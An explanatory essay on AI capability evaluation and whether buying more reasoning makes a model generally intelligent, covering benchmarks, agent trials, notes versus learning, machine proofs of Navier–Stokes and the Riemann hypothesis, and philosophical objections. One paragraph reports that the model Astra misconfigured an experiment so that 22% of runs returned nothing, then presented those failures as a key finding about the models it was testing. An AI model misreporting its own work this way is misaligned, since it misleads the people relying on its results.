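In November 2026, Google researchers released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test in which models answer very easy questions repeatedly. It has 544 questions about text and pictures. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, they form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The researchers kept a question only if people could answer it without expertise, if a mistake would look absurd, and if at least one of five leading models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The questions therefore deliberately over-represent known weaknesses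 of AI.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for a family if at least one of four answers was right, all five scored 100%. When they required all four to be right, the average fell to 85.8%. The best model, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Random mistakes alone would produce much of that fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes occurring at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The weakest model shown scored 18.6% on the strict measure and nearly 99% on the lenient one, almost exactly what random mistakes would produce in a model that is right two times in three. A person who was right 97% of the time and made mistakes at random would show the same gap.

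If the mistakes are random, a customer could remove most of them by buying more attempts and taking the majority answer. If a model is right 97% of the time, the majority of five independent answers would be right more than 99.9% of the time. This would not help when the model misreads a question the same way on every attempt.

Longer reasoning is less likely to fix most of the remaining errors. Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of the wrong answers as failures of visual perception, and find that extra reasoning helps far less with these than with text and symbol problems. This is probably because the model reasons from what it has already extracted from the picture. If it has seen only three of the four mugs without steam, reasoning further about those three won't reveal the fourth. A tool for enlarging parts of the picture might, but the exam allows no tools. A verifier wouldn't save much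 work either, since checking the answer also requires counting the mugs.

#### Research and office work

Tests of ordinary professional work show a different limitation. Epoch AI gives models jobs that its own staff do regularly, such as planning a research project, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. In the October round, it gave 11 tasks to six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to leave the task to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

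Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automating the work, because they may have earned their points on the easier requirements. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. They are still improving, though. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable one on the first try.

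In its own pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. More tokens would have helped the tested models, but the bigger failure was that Astra didn't check whether its setup had caused the result. More reasoning would have helped Astra only if it had used it for that check.

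In the November round, Hong found that even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, fell short of the standard for employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This last weakness could limit the benefit of paying for more attempts, because a model that can't recognise the better of two reports may produce a good one among fifty and choose another.

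*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) measures how OpenAI's own researchers fare with agents, grouping tasks by how long the company estimated a person would need. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the increase doesn't show how much the agents themselves improved.

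Results differed more between kinds of task than between these lengths. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of researchers' requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write the code that runs models for users. The summary above *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the other 75% as failures, but that share would also include tasks an agent completed after one hint from a researcher.

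The median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth a day. Success evidently still varied across tasks despite this generous spending. But OpenAI didn't compare the same task at different budgets, and the figures don't show how much was spent on the tasks that failed, so we can't tell from them whether ten times as much reasoning would have raised the 25%.

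### Learning that lasts beyond the run

A long run leaves the model's weights unchanged. If another customer gives the same model the same problem the next day, it starts over, and that customer may have to pay as much as the first. A person who spends a week on a hard problem, by contrast, usually gets better at similar problems. Researchers disagree about whether a system with fixed weights can learn continually in this way.

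Notes can replace more weight training than one might expect. A model's output depends on its weights and the text in its context window, so adding text can change what the model does, just as changing the weights can. Notes are well suited to facts, decisions, instructions and records of failed approaches, and they can also hold some skills. If an agent writes and saves a program that solves a kind of puzzle, it can solve such puzzles later without working out the method again. A long context window can also hold a manual or hundreds of worked examples, from which a model can often pick up a pattern.

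This is why Brockman thinks it matters little where the memory is located. Hendrycks and colleagues instead think a long context hides the lack of an ability.

In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used an analogy to argue against notes. He imagined a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt, sends them away after the first mistake, and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played. No student would learn to play well, however good the instructions became, because much of the skill comes from practice and can't be put into words. Patel concluded that businesses would struggle to use models as they use employees, who become valuable by absorbing context and correcting their own small failures over months.

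The analogy is strongest for skills that depend on perception or taste. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a crowded chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Having the examples in its context window didn't give the model the designer's visual judgment. One chart is weak evidence. The designer also had experience with Epoch's work, but the role of such experience is the point in dispute.

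The analogy is weaker where a model already has the underlying skill. A saxophone student who has never played can't follow instructions about phrasing, but a model that already programs well can follow a note explaining that a company's payment system rejects dates in the American format. Much of what a new employee learns in the first month is this kind of detail. A better test than either analogy would be to give an agent a hundred jobs of an unfamiliar type in a row, let it keep its notes, and compare it with a copy whose notes the testers erase after every job. If only the agent with notes improves, the notes account for at least some of the learning. If its progress stops while people given the same jobs keep getting better, the agent still lacks something that people use to learn.

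Notes also have practical drawbacks that weights don't. At Astra's price of $10 per million tokens read, a million tokens of notes adds $10 to every request that includes them, or $10,000 over a thousand requests, unless the seller discounts text the model has read before. An agent can avoid this expense by searching its notes and reading only the relevant ones, but it will miss a relevant note if it doesn't think to search for it. A mistaken note can also mislead the agent in every later task until something prompts it to check.

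Changing a model's weights during use, by training it on new material, can damage what it learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A company that adjusted a model separately for every customer would also have to store many versions, and its safety tests of the original would no longer cover them all.

AI companies already have a slower way to turn long runs into lasting ability. They can train the next model on the current model's successful reasoning, so that later models need fewer steps for the same problem. This may partly explain why Astra can answer questions in one pass that GPT-5.5 could not, though OpenAI hasn't said how much it contributed. A series of models can therefore learn from experience even if each model's weights stay fixed while customers use it. But the customer has to wait for the next release, and the company may not train it on what that customer's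 agent learned.

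## Hard problems solved by large runs, and what counts as one system

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by running about 10,000 copies of a model at once. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution since 2000, when it made the problem one of its Millennium Prize Problems. The proof required great depth, but many agents produced it under human direction, so it is unclear how much evidence it gives about the breadth of any one machine's abilities.

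### Eighty-eight hours on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time, a breakdown called a singularity. Proving any one of four statements solves the Clay Mathematics Institute's official version of the problem. In statements A and B the flow always stays smooth, and in C and D it can break down.

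According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It had begun training an internal model "significantly more capable" than Astra four days earlier, and it decided to try this model on every open prize problem and some easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff divided them into groups whose members could message one another, and gave the groups different versions of each problem.

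One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a flow that develops a singularity. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

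The group that succeeded had received such help. It proved statements C and D on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Astra then took 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. At Astra's public price, those tokens would cost $6.5 million. If 10,000 agents shared the writing equally, each produced about 13 million tokens, at a cost of $650. Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, does the same calculation for the 300 billion tokens that the agents wrote on all the problems and gets $15 million. The internal model has no public price, but these figures are consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives mentioned, according to Axios'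 *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The $15 million figure may be fairer, because OpenAI didn't know in advance which problem the agents would solve.

The agents built on a strategy that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid. The two had combined an infinite sequence of layers, each driven by a smooth outside force, into a flow with a singularity. Combining the layers made the force rough, and Clay's problem requires a smooth one, so the remaining step was to keep it smooth.

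Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* adds that many experts think of the problem as having no outside force, and that the method may not work without one. OpenAI solved the problem as Clay wrote it, but some mathematicians may feel it used a loophole. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger solution.

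Buckmaster had earlier accused OpenAI of concentrating on the version with an outside force only after hearing about his work with Alpöge. OpenAI replies that its groups covered all versions of the problem and that it saw none of the pair's work before they published it. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to train its models. Even a vague hint about which version to work on could have saved a lot of computing.

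### A cheap proof and one without a price

Solving a famous problem doesn't always take a large run. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had answered a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946: if you place *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points in a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A rescaled grid gives more, but its total grows only slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

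OpenAI says the model is general-purpose, with no training specifically for mathematics and no software for searching through proof strategies. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* calls the run "a straightforward query to a chatbot".

*Can AI Solve Math Olympiad Problems for Under $1000?* puts the cost of the computing below $1,000, citing the newsletter Latent Space. This is weak evidence. The same article says the proof passed a check in Lean, whereas OpenAI says a group of outside mathematicians checked it. OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computing, but its announcement gives no cost in dollars. The figure is plausible for one run, since $1,000 buys 20 million tokens at Astra's price. But OpenAI was trying the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and $1,000 wouldn't cover the runs on problems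 it failed to solve.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which controls how regularly prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He published it as 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a conventional paper.

Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing he used. In *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Grey Enlightenment guesses that it was at least 1,000 times what the blogger had used on his own mathematical project, which cost $1,300 in subscriptions and extra credits. That guess would suggest a cost of $1.3 million or more, but subscription prices may not reflect the cost of computing.

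The length of the proof is also a poor guide to its total cost. At an assumed 15 tokens per line, the published code contains about 260 million tokens, which would cost only $13,000 to write once at Astra's price. Most of the expense would have come from failed attempts, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many there were.

| | Unit distance (May) | Navier–Stokes (September) | Riemann hypothesis (November) |
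|---|---|---|---|
| AI used | One general-purpose OpenAI model | About 10,000 agents on an OpenAI model, then Astra | Claude |
| Human direction | Choosing the problem | Choosing versions, moving agents, sharing ideas between groups | Months of guidance from an expert |
| Tokens written | Not disclosed | About 130 billion | Not disclosed |
| Cost | Reportedly under $1,000 | Millions of dollars | Not disclosed |
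| How people checked it | Outside mathematicians | Lean | Lean |

These prices may fall. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Noam Brown (2026) suggests that an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That would be a 10,000-fold drop in a year, far more than the 13-fold annual drop that Epoch AI estimates for tasks in general. At Epoch AI's rate, a $6.5 million run would still cost about $500,000 after one year and $3,000 after three.

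### Does a hard enough problem require general intelligence?

Anyone who takes these proofs as a sign of AGI has to argue that solving hard problems in one field shows ability in many others. OpenAI makes this argument in its unit distance announcement. A model must keep a long argument coherent, connect distant fields and satisfy experts to produce such a proof, and OpenAI expects the same abilities to be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. The unit distance proof does connect distant fields, since it uses tools from algebraic number theory to answer a question about points on a plane.

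Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, gave a related reason for valuing the Riemann hypothesis. He said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two previously unconnected areas (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). If so, a machine that found the proof would have had to do more than apply known methods. Williams reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains either.

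People have inferred general intelligence from skill at a single task before, in chess. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone, because playing that well would require general intelligence. Deep Blue disproved this in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on special chips and could do nothing else. Human champions need memory, planning and concentration, which they also use elsewhere, but the machine reached their level by a different method. Buckmaster called September's results "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" to describe how much they would change his field, but the comparison is also a reason not to infer general intelligence from a spectacular win.

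The comparison isn't exact, because IBM built Deep Blue for chess, whereas OpenAI's unit distance model was general-purpose. A success is good evidence of breadth only if a narrow system would have been much less likely to achieve it. Suppose a system is equally likely to be general or narrow. If a general system had a 20% chance of finding the proof and a narrow one had 10%, the proof raises the probability that the system is general from 50% to 67%. If a narrow system had only a 0.1% chance, the proof raises that probability to more than 99%.

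Nobody knows these chances for a famous conjecture, but narrow systems have done surprisingly well in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which could only work on formal proofs, and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are far easier than the Navier–Stokes problem, so this result doesn't prove that a narrow system could have solved Navier–Stokes.

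Announced successes may also be a biased sample. AI companies try many problems and announce the ones they solve, which may be the ones that suit their models. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI. He points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerous AI. This is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking within mathematics, but it doesn't extend to other kinds of work, because choosing a problem in advance doesn't show that solving it takes broad ability.

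Knowledge could explain some of the depth. Tao said earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems reminded him of "a really clever student who has memorized everything for the test", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. A model that has read most of published mathematics can notice a link between two fields that few people know well. The number theorist Arul Shankar thinks the unit distance proof goes further and contains "original ingenious ideas". Either way, the breadth is within mathematics, and Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

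Anyone could see that Deep Blue did nothing but play chess, so nobody needed to infer its breadth from its play. Current models accept almost any request, which lets evaluators measure their breadth directly with the kinds of tests that Legg or Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Those results should count for much more than an inference from one proof, however hard the proof was.

### What the proof checker contributed

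Nobody could read 17.4 million lines of code and vouch for them. The Riemann proof was usable only because mathematicians could check it by machine, and even that took some care. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed about proofs of this kind:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the original conjecture?
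- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement and not some other one?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step?

Only the first of these requires much human judgement. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also found no errors.

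On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a human mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, also released a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Mathematicians accepted Alpöge's proof first, even though its written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, because a computer could check it.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. If a model wrote a 250,000-page plan for reorganising a country's hospitals, officials would have no way of knowing whether it was sound, and would struggle to tell a better plan from a worse one. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That covers a great deal, including much of AI research, but it leaves out many of the tasks in a definition that requires human breadth.

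The proof checker explains only part of this success. In OpenAI's account, the agents had a proof of Navier–Stokes before Astra began to formalise it. They could run code and may have checked parts of the argument as they went, but they apparently had to judge for themselves which approaches were promising. People checked the unit distance proof, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues simplified and generalised it. So a model can reach a deep result without a program to check each step, at least when the whole argument is short enough for experts to read.

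### Physics as of 1911

In each of these cases, people had already stated the problem. Demis Hassabis thinks an AGI should also be able to come up with a great conjecture, and he has suggested a harder test. According to an October 2026 report in the Free Press Journal, the test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

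Such a system couldn't have memorised the theory or anything later physicists wrote about it, which removes the doubt Tao raised. Physicists could also check the answer, because they already knew in 1911 that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference.

The test is hard to run fairly. Testers who requested a theory in which matter curves space and time would give away the central idea. Developers train current models on trillions of tokens, and far less text survives from before 1911, so a failure might only reflect a shortage of data. But Einstein needed only a tiny fraction of that text, and under a definition that requires efficient learning, needing much more than he did would count against the machine. Testers would also have to decide how much computation to allow. Einstein spent about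 eight years on the theory, and a machine that tried billions of candidate equations against Mercury's orbit might find the right ones without much insight.

Hassabis's test fits his own high standard for AGI much better than it fits a standard based on ordinary people, almost all of whom would fail it. Failing it would therefore reveal little about whether a system is generally intelligent. Passing would be strong evidence of originality in physics, but the system could still be unable to run a shop or comfort a child.

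Einstein also had help. He didn't know the geometry he needed, so his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, found it for him and worked with him on an early version of general relativity. We still credit Einstein with general intelligence, because a person can need a colleague's help on one problem and manage most others without it. With AI, it is often much less clear what counts as part of the system and what counts as outside help.

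### A model, its notes and its copies

If "the system" means one fixed set of weights, no system solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI changed the model during the run, used Codex to combine the groups' ideas, and used Astra for the formal proof. The AGI Society declines to credit the proof to Astra for a similar reason. If a company could combine the achievements of different models, one that sold a chess program and a translation program could claim to have a single machine that does both.

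A rule that any change in weights makes a new system would be too strict for people. A mathematician's brain changes during a week of work, and we still say the same person finished the proof. But the agents' new weights came from further training by OpenAI, not from what the agents had learned about fluids. This was more like replacing a team of researchers with a better-educated team that could read its predecessors' notes.

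Treating the whole run as the system solves this problem and creates a worse one. A system can only have breadth if people can use it again on a different task. A run ends when the proof is finished, so nobody can then ask it to translate a poem or book a flight.

A model with its harness can be reused, and the closest human comparison is a person with a notebook and a computer. People use notes in almost all serious work and still get credit for the result. It seems fair to treat a model the same way if it wrote the notes itself and its harness works for any task, as with the adapter that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. If engineers fill the harness with advice about one problem, they deserve part of the credit. The unit distance result is the easiest of the three to credit to a model, because OpenAI describes little else that could have contributed.

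A group of thousands of copies is fairly compared with a team of people, as in Richard Ngo's definition of AGI for groups. About a hundred mathematicians spent decades on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills more than 10,000 pages. We credit that proof to the group rather than to each member. By the same reasoning, the Navier–Stokes proof belongs to the group of agents.

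A human team can have great breadth because its members know different things, and a geometer can't replace a number theorist without years of study. Copies of one model, however, all have the same weights, so in principle one copy could do the whole group's work by playing each agent in turn and saving that agent's notes. At 100 tokens a second, it would take about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. The group is therefore faster, but it needs no ability that a single copy with the same notes would lack.

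For identical copies, it makes more sense to count the number of agents as part of the budget than as part of the system. A limit on total tokens would cover both one copy working for years and thousands working for days. This reasoning no longer applies once developers train the copies to specialise. Noam Brown expects billions of lasting agents that specialise and share knowledge as people do, and such a group would be much more like a real team.

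The forecasting site Metaculus has tried to rule out systems merely assembled from specialised parts. One of its best-known questions, about when the first general AI will appear, requires a single system to pass four tests: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembling a complicated model car from instructions, answering exam questions in many subjects, and solving programming problems. The system must also be "unified", meaning that it should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car.

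This requirement is about how the parts work together, so it doesn't matter how many copies are running. Ten thousand agents could count as unified if a user could give them any of the four tasks and then question them about their work. A program that passed each task to a separate specialist would fail if the specialist building the car couldn't discuss it. The boundary isn't sharp, because engineers could connect the specialists well enough to answer questions about one another's work, and the human brain also has specialised regions. Metaculus's rule still excludes combining the achievements of unconnected models, and it is stricter than the AGI Society's point alone.

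None of Metaculus's four tests involves a famous conjecture, so the Navier–Stokes agents would have had to do other tasks, including physical work, to meet its standard.

### When an expert guides the model

Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof is harder to classify. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

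Comparisons with what Claude can do alone are rough. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had an unreleased research version attempt the Riemann hypothesis at the request of someone who isn't a mathematician. It wrote about 31 million tokens and failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The later success could have come from Alpöge's guidance, a better model, more computing or all of these. Torres reports that Quanta Magazine drew a contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude and 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt. Those results are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert, though none is as famous.

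Universities award doctorates to students whose supervisors suggested the problem and the method, but they usually also examine the student alone. A test of AGI needs something like that examination, because an expert such as Alpöge who stays with the machine can supply whatever it lacks.

A reasonable rule is to allow the machine the help that a person in the same role would get, since employees receive instructions and researchers have managers who decide which projects continue. By that standard, Claude, in its work on the Riemann hypothesis, resembles a brilliant collaborator more than an independent mathematician, and OpenAI's agents resemble a research department with human managers.

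The managers' decisions may have mattered a great deal. They judged that Navier–Stokes had become the most promising problem, moved the agents to it and chose when the groups should share their findings. OpenAI says that its later prompts drew on the agents' own results, and Codex combined those results, so a model might be able to make the remaining decisions too. OpenAI could test this by giving the agents a new set of open problems and letting a model choose which ones they work on.

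## The argument that purchased reasoning is general intelligence

Suppose a future model needs no managers. A customer gives it a task and enough money, and sooner or later it does whatever the reference human could have done, whether that is writing a tax return or planning a wedding. There is a simple argument that such a model is an AGI, however much it costs to run:

1. General intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, not how it does it.
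2. Limits on time and money concern the use of a system, not its ability.
3. One model, run for long enough, can do every cognitive task that the reference human can do.
4. So that model is an AGI.

The conclusion follows if AGI means the ability to do every such task. Many definitions require only "most" or "almost all" tasks, which would make the argument easier to defend. But a famous proof is only one task, so it gives the argument little support under either kind of definition.

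### Does it matter how a system does a task?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend the view that only behaviour counts. They point out that we judge other people's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and they want to judge machines the same way. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, quotes the passage in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post that drew replies from several philosophers.

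In one reply, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raises the old objection about a giant table of stored answers, and also explains why judging people by their behaviour usually works. We know that another person's answers come from a brain like ours, so similar behaviour is good evidence of a similar process. He compares this to shopping for fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that skilled people have been making imitation apples.

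Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, also objects to treating people and language models alike. Engineers built the models to predict tokens, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism is enough to explain the models' behavior without assuming any intelligence. But the same reasoning could be applied to people if neuroscientists worked out how the brain produces thought, which Vannacci notes nobody fully understands. That discovery would explain how human intelligence works without showing that people lack it.

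There is also experimental evidence that people and models can reach the same answer in different ways. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe a comparison in which both rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hedge or withhold judgement while the models answered confidently. This difference is real, but it is a difference in behaviour, so a tester who also scored confidence would find it without looking inside the model.

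The same goes for their example of pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen. Anyone who doubts that the pigeons understand what a person is can set them another task that requires that understanding. Both examples are reasons to test more widely, but neither shows that a system could pass every test and still lack general intelligence.

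How a system works still matters as evidence, because nobody can run every test. If a system has done 20 tasks, knowing whether it reasoned or looked up the answers helps predict whether it can do the next one. This weakens another argument from Chen and colleagues, who say that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models now provide. We can do this because we know which human abilities go together. Someone who can explain a proof can almost certainly count the mugs in a photograph. That kind of inference is unsafe with a model, as it was with Deep Blue.

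### Does a slow or expensive success count?

Chen and colleagues also defend the premise about time and money. In an account of their article for the University of California, Erika Johnson writes that they regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of what it is. They give the example of two equally good chess masters, one of whom took ten years to reach that level and the other one year.

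The example is convincing about the time spent learning, but it doesn't cover the time spent playing. Both masters have to move before their clocks run out. Someone who needed a week to find each move could not compete with them, even if every move was excellent.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, replying on Daily Nous, suggests that speed may be part of intelligence. He reads Turing as saying that intelligence is behaviour that suits a range of circumstances, and such behaviour presumably has to be fast enough. His example is Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine when given that machine's description. It usually runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates, so Easwaran thinks it could be much less intelligent.

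A defender of the argument can concede that some tasks have deadlines. A model that takes an hour over each sentence can't interpret at a meeting, for example. The premise about time then applies only to tasks without a deadline. But this concession makes it harder for one model to count as able to do every task, since some tasks require speed.

A spending limit on a model works much like a time limit, because much of the model's price pays for the computation that produces the answer. A customer who refuses to pay more is usually refusing further reasoning or further attempts. A surgeon's fee seems easier to separate from her ability, since raising it from $5,000 to $5 million doesn't make her any worse at operating.

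A very loose time limit also blurs the difference between being able to do something and being able to learn it. In *David Deutsch*, Patel's podcast interview with the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, Deutsch mentions a man named Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want to do the work of learning it. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents him from learning it, but nobody would say that he can speak Mandarin now.

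If a model gets credit for what it could do after months of work, the reference human should get the same months, which raises the standard the model has to meet.

### Some budget for each task, or one budget for all

The claim that one model can do every task if it runs for long enough is ambiguous. It could mean that each task has some budget, possibly enormous, at which the model succeeds. Or it could mean that one affordable budget is enough for whatever task comes up. Let *S*(*t*, *b*) mean that the model succeeds at task *t* with budget *b*, and let *L* be the most that anyone is willing to pay for one task. The two claims are:

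- **Flexible budget:** ∀*t* ∃*b* *S*(*t*, *b*). For every task there is a budget that is enough.
- **Fixed budget:** ∃*b* ≤ *L* ∀*t* *S*(*t*, *b*). There is a budget no larger than *L* that is enough for every task.

The flexible claim doesn't imply the fixed one. Everyone has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one woman is everyone's mother. The invented figures below describe a model for which the flexible claim is true and the fixed claim is false, if customers will pay at most $1,000 per task:

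| Task | Smallest budget that works | Possible for $1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a tenancy agreement | $1 | Yes |
| Fix a bug in an unfamiliar program | $15 | Yes |
| Reconcile a small shop's yearly accounts | $300 | Yes |
| Plan a wedding for 150 guests | $8,000 | No |
| Find two swapped labels in a photograph of a fuse box | $60,000 | No |
| Learn an office's routines and work there for a month | $2,000,000 | No |

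This model can do three of the six tasks for $1,000 each, four for $10,000 and five for $100,000. A budget of $2 million per task covers all six. Any finite list of tasks has such a budget if every task has a price and the model doesn't do worse with more money, because the highest price is enough for all the others. The fixed claim fails here only because nobody would pay that much for a month of office work.

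If the range of tasks is endless, there may be no budget large enough for all of them, even if each has a finite price. Suppose a job that takes a person *n* days costs $10 × 2^*n* to do with the model. A 10-day job then costs about $10,000, a 20-day job about $10 million and a 30-day job about $11 billion.

Some tasks may also be impossible for a model at any budget. Extra reasoning does little for a model that has misread a picture, and it is still unclear whether notes can replace lasting learning in every kind of work. If even one task on the list is impossible, both claims are false. A defender could reply that an AGI need only do almost all tasks, but would then have to show that the impossible ones are rare.

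The flexible claim is also too easy to satisfy where a program can check the answers, since even exhaustive search would satisfy it. It is nearly impossible to refute by experiment, because if a model fails with $1 million, a defender of the claim can always say that the model needed $2 million. The fixed claim is much more useful, since a tester can choose a task, spend $1,000 and see whether the model succeeds.

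### A dog's mind at high speed

The flexible claim relies on the idea that a mind that keeps working will eventually succeed. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, questions this idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He uses "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster. He thinks "strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, and illustrates the difference by asking whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living".

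In another example, Vinge imagines one mind running a million times faster than another. At that rate, the dog would live its thousand years in under nine hours. It might become extremely good at finding food and judging its owner's mood, but the extra speed would not enable it to do algebra.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, seems to take the opposite view. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other. Human brains can therefore think anything an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and he argues that technology can remove those limitations too. If minds differed only in speed and memory, a mind with less of either could catch up by running for longer and keeping better notes.

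But Deutsch doesn't think a dog is a slow person. He told Patel that the argument about speed and memory concerns hardware, and that software is a separate question. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, but the ape's existing program would not become human by running faster. In his view, animals have very sophisticated inherited programs but can't create explanations. Patel suggests that a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle has formed and tested a theory. Deutsch replies that a program for jumping onto branches could produce the same behaviour.

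So Vinge and Deutsch largely agree about the dog. Vinge adds that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" its mind before speeding it up, which is much like changing the ape's program. They disagree about people. Vinge thinks some minds might differ profoundly from ours in a way that speed doesn't explain, while Deutsch thinks people can already understand anything that any other mind can.

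Universality does little to support the argument about bought reasoning. An ordinary laptop is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch argues that universality shows AGI must be possible, because some program could reproduce whatever a brain does "given enough time and memory". He also says in the essay that the field had made no progress in six decades. Universal computers existed throughout that time, but nobody had found the right program. Running a different program for longer doesn't guarantee that it will find the right one.

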